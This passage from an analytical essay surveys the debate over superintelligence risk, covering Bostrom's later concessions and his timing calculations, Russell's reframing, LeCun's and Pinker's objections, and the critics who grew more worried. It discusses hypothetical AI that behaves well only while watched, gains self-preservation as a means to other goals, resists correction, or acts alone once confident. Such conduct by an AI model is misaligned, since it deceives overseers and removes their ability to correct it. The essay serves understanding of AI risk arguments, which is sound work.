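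Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy do reply to it, suggesting that people might get only one chance to test a superintelligent machine. This is the most important disagreement in the passage, because engineers normally make things safe by testing them, finding faults and trying again. In a longer exchange than a footnote allows, Pinker could answer that engineers would test many weaker versions first. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy would then have to explain why those tests might not reveal the danger, for instance because a machine behaved well only while it was being watched.

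Russell's chapter also gives only part of LeCun's position. It quotes him as saying that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, and replies that self-preservation will arise anyway as a means to other goals. In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes at greater length, LeCun mentions this reply and rejects it with the same argument about safeguards that he used against Russell. Readers of Russell's chapter alone might think LeCun had never considered the point.

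### Lists by sceptics

Sceptics have compiled lists too, but the main ones collect their own arguments. MIRI counted twenty-two arguments in Cegłowski's talk, half about the reasoning and half about the people who believe it. Kelly built his essay around five claims. Neither works through a full set of the other side's replies, as a good list of objections and answers should. David Thorstad comes closer, but his criticisms are spread over several papers. Sceptics probably have little wish to spend months cataloguing the arguments for a danger they think is imaginary.

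A personal wiki's *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes some objections from people who may accept that the danger is real. One is that enough researchers are already working on the problem, so one more would add little. Another is that even a badly designed superintelligence might fail to kill everyone, in which case a selfish person would do better to prepare to survive it. Most compilers of the other lists neglect such arguments because they are trying to persuade readers that the danger exists.

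Russell ends his chapter with a joke by Scott Alexander in which the sceptics and the believers hold the same position and differ only in which half they state first. Both think that a few bright people should start working on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. By 2024 the joke no longer described Bengio, who wanted regulation, treaties and a massive collective effort.

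## What the authors conceded and which critics changed their minds

While Bengio grew more worried, Bostrom began to put less emphasis on the danger. He has not withdrawn his argument, but he now also worries that fear could stop people from ever building superintelligence.

### What Bostrom wanted from the book

In the afterword to the paperback of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still stressed the need to be aware of the risks. A few years after the book came out, he told the writer Andy Fitch, in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*, that he had wanted to draw attention to the danger, break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and give people a more realistic picture of the future. He thought he had achieved the first aim, and that the field now needed a constructive use for people's concern more than it needed further concern. He did not want panic, and he feared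 that if AI developers felt they were being treated as villains, they would band together and deny that there was any risk.

Fitch suggested that academics might find such a speculative book less than rigorous. Bostrom largely agreed, and said he would have used a more mathematical method if one existed. But people have to act on some guess about the future, he said, so he used the best methods available, and "sometimes those aren't very rigorous". He thus conceded much of Wilks's complaint about decorative mathematics, but he wanted readers to improve on the book, not to take it less seriously as Wilks had urged.

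He conceded less about science fiction. He thought films mislead us because they need human characters and problems that take time to solve, so we overrate dangers that make good stories and underrate those that don't, such as the world ending suddenly. He also rejected the idea of an all-powerful machine, which he said belonged to theology.

Bostrom had been willing to argue against himself from the start. In his 2014 Reddit session, a student asked him for reasons not to spend time and money on existential risk. Bostrom offered several:

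- Studying the dangers might produce information that makes them worse.
- Ethical theories that add up everyone's welfare might be false, and preventing extinction might then matter much less.
- For a selfish person, the risk might be too small, or too hard to change, to be worth any effort.

In the same session he said it would be bad news if superintelligence turned out to be physically impossible, so his later remarks about never building it should have surprised people less than they did.

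### Too much alarm?

Bostrom made those remarks in an interview with UnHerd (2023) that November, a few days after Britain's AI Safety Summit. He said it would be "tragic" if people never developed advanced AI. He had begun to worry that criticism of AI might turn into a stampede and end in a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, but less so than a year earlier. He also said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised, and that people should be slightly more concerned than they were.

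The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presented Bostrom's interview as a retreat. Its headline said the doomers were "Going Too Far", though the article reported that Bostrom still thought concern was too low. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a forum post about the reaction, points out that he spent roughly the first 80% of the interview on existential risk and the rest on concern overshooting.

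Bostrom's best argument for building AI was about the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of killing everyone. If they arrive in that order, humanity has to survive all three, and its chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. If superintelligence comes first and then protects people from the other two, the chance is 90%. Bostrom admitted that this was too simple, because people also need time to prepare for AI. If hurrying raised the risk from AI to 30%, the chance of survival would fall to 70% and the advantage would disappear. The argument also works only if a superintelligence that does not kill us is able and willing to protect us.

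Bostrom credited the change in public opinion mainly to technical progress, as people had watched each version of GPT improve on the last. If he was right, much of the new concern came from people being impressed by the technology and is only weak evidence that his reasoning convinced them.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery, where some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. The patient has severe heart disease and may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that goes well could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

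He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If nobody aged, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

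which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years. In another variation, he discounts the future so that each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before. The middle line below shows the simple choice with that discount applied and the 40 years treated as a constant yearly risk of death.

| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Risk of catastrophe that cancels the benefit |
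|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% |
| 1,400 more years, discounted at 3% a year | About 44% |
| 60 more years | 33% |

Even the lowest of these is far above the one in ten that Ord estimated in *The Precipice*. But a high limit does not justify launching at once, because waiting might make the launch safer. About 62 million people die each year, or nearly 0.8% of everyone alive. By a simple head count, a year's delay helps existing people only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. That seems a modest reduction if the risk is 20%, but if the risk is 1%, a year of research would have to remove most of it.

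Bostrom draws similar advice from his fuller models. He usually recommends launching as soon as possible when the initial risk is low and waiting when it is higher, though rarely for more than a few years. Very fast progress in safety favours an early launch because the danger soon shrinks, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. For many settings he recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it. In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026), who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, summarised the message as "we should go for it", which omits the advice to wait or pause.

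Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. Unlike a death in surgery, a failed launch would leave nobody alive and prevent all later generations. The journalist Steven Levy put this to Bostrom in Wired. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom replied that he had always been very concerned about that, but was asking here what would be best for people alive now. He called himself a "fretful optimist". In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that anyone deciding on the best date overall would have to consider factors he left out.

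So the paper doesn't contradict *Superintelligence*. Bostrom ended the book by calling the reduction of existential risk the main moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", meaning one that counts possible future people. From that perspective, as he had argued in 2003, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. His recommendations in the two works differ only because he counts different people in each, and he has not said which perspective should prevail.

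Some early admirers were still dismayed. Olle Häggström, who had compared the book to *Silent Spring*, read the paper as mostly favouring rushing ahead, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. On Bostrom's figures, someone his age has more reason than a young person to want superintelligence soon, so his objection is hardly selfish.

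Bostrom has also said that events have gone better than he might have feared. He points out in Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années* that current systems are close to human level in some respects, speak naturally and understand our concepts. He also says their gradual improvement has given people time to take the problem seriously, which a sudden breakthrough would not have. This concedes something to Davis, who expected machines to be able to understand human ethics, and to Hanson, who doubted a sudden leap. But Bostrom adds that the control problem is far from solved and the risk is still considerable.

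### How Russell rebuilt the case

Russell's *Human Compatible* avoids several of the objections to Bostrom because it begins with the objectives that engineers already give to machines. Most of what Hanson and Thorstad say about growth therefore does not apply to it. Russell's social-media example is also harder to dismiss as science fiction, because it concerns a system that billions of people have used.

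Facebook could change its software's objective, so Russell's new starting point does not by itself lead to a catastrophe. His argument still requires a machine capable enough to resist correction, which is the part LeCun and Leslie doubted.

Russell's remedy also weakens as a machine learns. In the earlier example of a plan worth either 10 or minus 10, asking the owner was worth 5 more than acting alone. If the machine becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 on average and asking is worth 9.9, so it will act alone if the delay from asking would lose more than 0.1. That is harmless if its confidence is justified, but disastrous if it has misunderstood what people want. He openly discusses such difficulties, and devotes a chapter to the problems his proposal faces because people are numerous, inconsistent and sometimes malicious.

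Barrat added a preface to *Our Final Invention* in 2023. He was glad that many researchers now shared his alarm, but frightened that technology executives, whom he considered greedy, had released systems based on language models to the public. He described these systems as self-improving, although in 2023 people still did nearly all the work of improving them.

Tegmark turned to campaigning. In March 2023 his Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Tegmark wants to stop development well before the final stage, when Bostrom would pause it briefly. In a 2024 talk revisiting *The Precipice*, Ord thought the news about AI was mixed. He considered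 language models less alien than the game-playing agents he had in mind when he wrote the book, because they learn from human writing, but he also thought companies were racing harder.

### Critics and doubters who grew more worried

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, and that he no longer did. This was mainly a change in his timeline, since he had never been a sceptic about the danger. In the New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, he expected no human-level AI before 2070, but he also remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

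Hinton gave one reason that concerns the argument itself and not just when such machines might arrive. Many copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then share everything they have learned almost at once, while people must pass on knowledge slowly in words. Neil Lawrence had noticed the same difference in 2016 but concluded that machines might never match some human abilities, whereas Hinton concluded that they might have the better way of learning. This supports the first premise, that machines can surpass human intelligence, but has no bearing on what their goals would be.

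Bengio's change of mind was also partly about dates. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI, which had seemed decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. But he also changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, a premise Brundage had cited him as doubting in 2015. *The window for action may close* (Stan 2026) reports that in September 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger such an explosion. AI that helps with research makes an explosion easier to imagine but does not yet show that his earlier doubt was mistaken.

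The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had argued for decades that programs could imitate intelligence without having much of it. In 2023 he said that language models had shaken his most basic beliefs and that he expected AI to eclipse humanity before long. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opens her 2019 book on AI with an earlier meeting at Google, where he said he was terrified that simple methods might reproduce what he most valued in the human mind. His fear bears on the objection that real intelligence needs something like a human self, but he was afraid that machines would outdo us, which they could do without wanting to harm us.

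Changes of mind like these are weak evidence about Bostrom's argument. They get more news coverage than unchanged opinions, and an expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of what goals a superintelligence would have. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and they still disagree. Anyone who counts Hinton's alarm in favour of the argument should also count Bostrom's fear of too much alarm against it. A change of mind is more useful when it comes with a reason that other people can check, as Hinton's remark about copying does.

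### Critics who did not

In June 2023 LeCun and Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun argued that the systems people should worry about do not exist yet, because language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan. This argument is about timing and has become harder to defend as AI agents improve. He also argued, as he had in his 2019 reply to Russell, that engineers will build safeguards into the objectives of later systems. Mitchell thought the existential threat scenarios were speculative and drew attention away from present harms.

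Rodney Brooks still held to his long forecasts in January 2026. Lawrence sharpened his objection in *The Atomic Human* (2024), where he compares artificial general intelligence to an "artificial general vehicle", which he considers absurd because the best vehicle depends on the journey. The comparison repeats Kelly's point that abilities differ, and it has the same weakness. A company with enough lorries, ships and aircraft can deliver almost anything, even though no single vehicle is best for every journey.

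Pinker's main argument, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, never depended on when brilliant machines would arrive. Evidence about how trained systems behave could refute it, for example if they regularly sought power that their tasks did not require and that nobody had trained them to seek.
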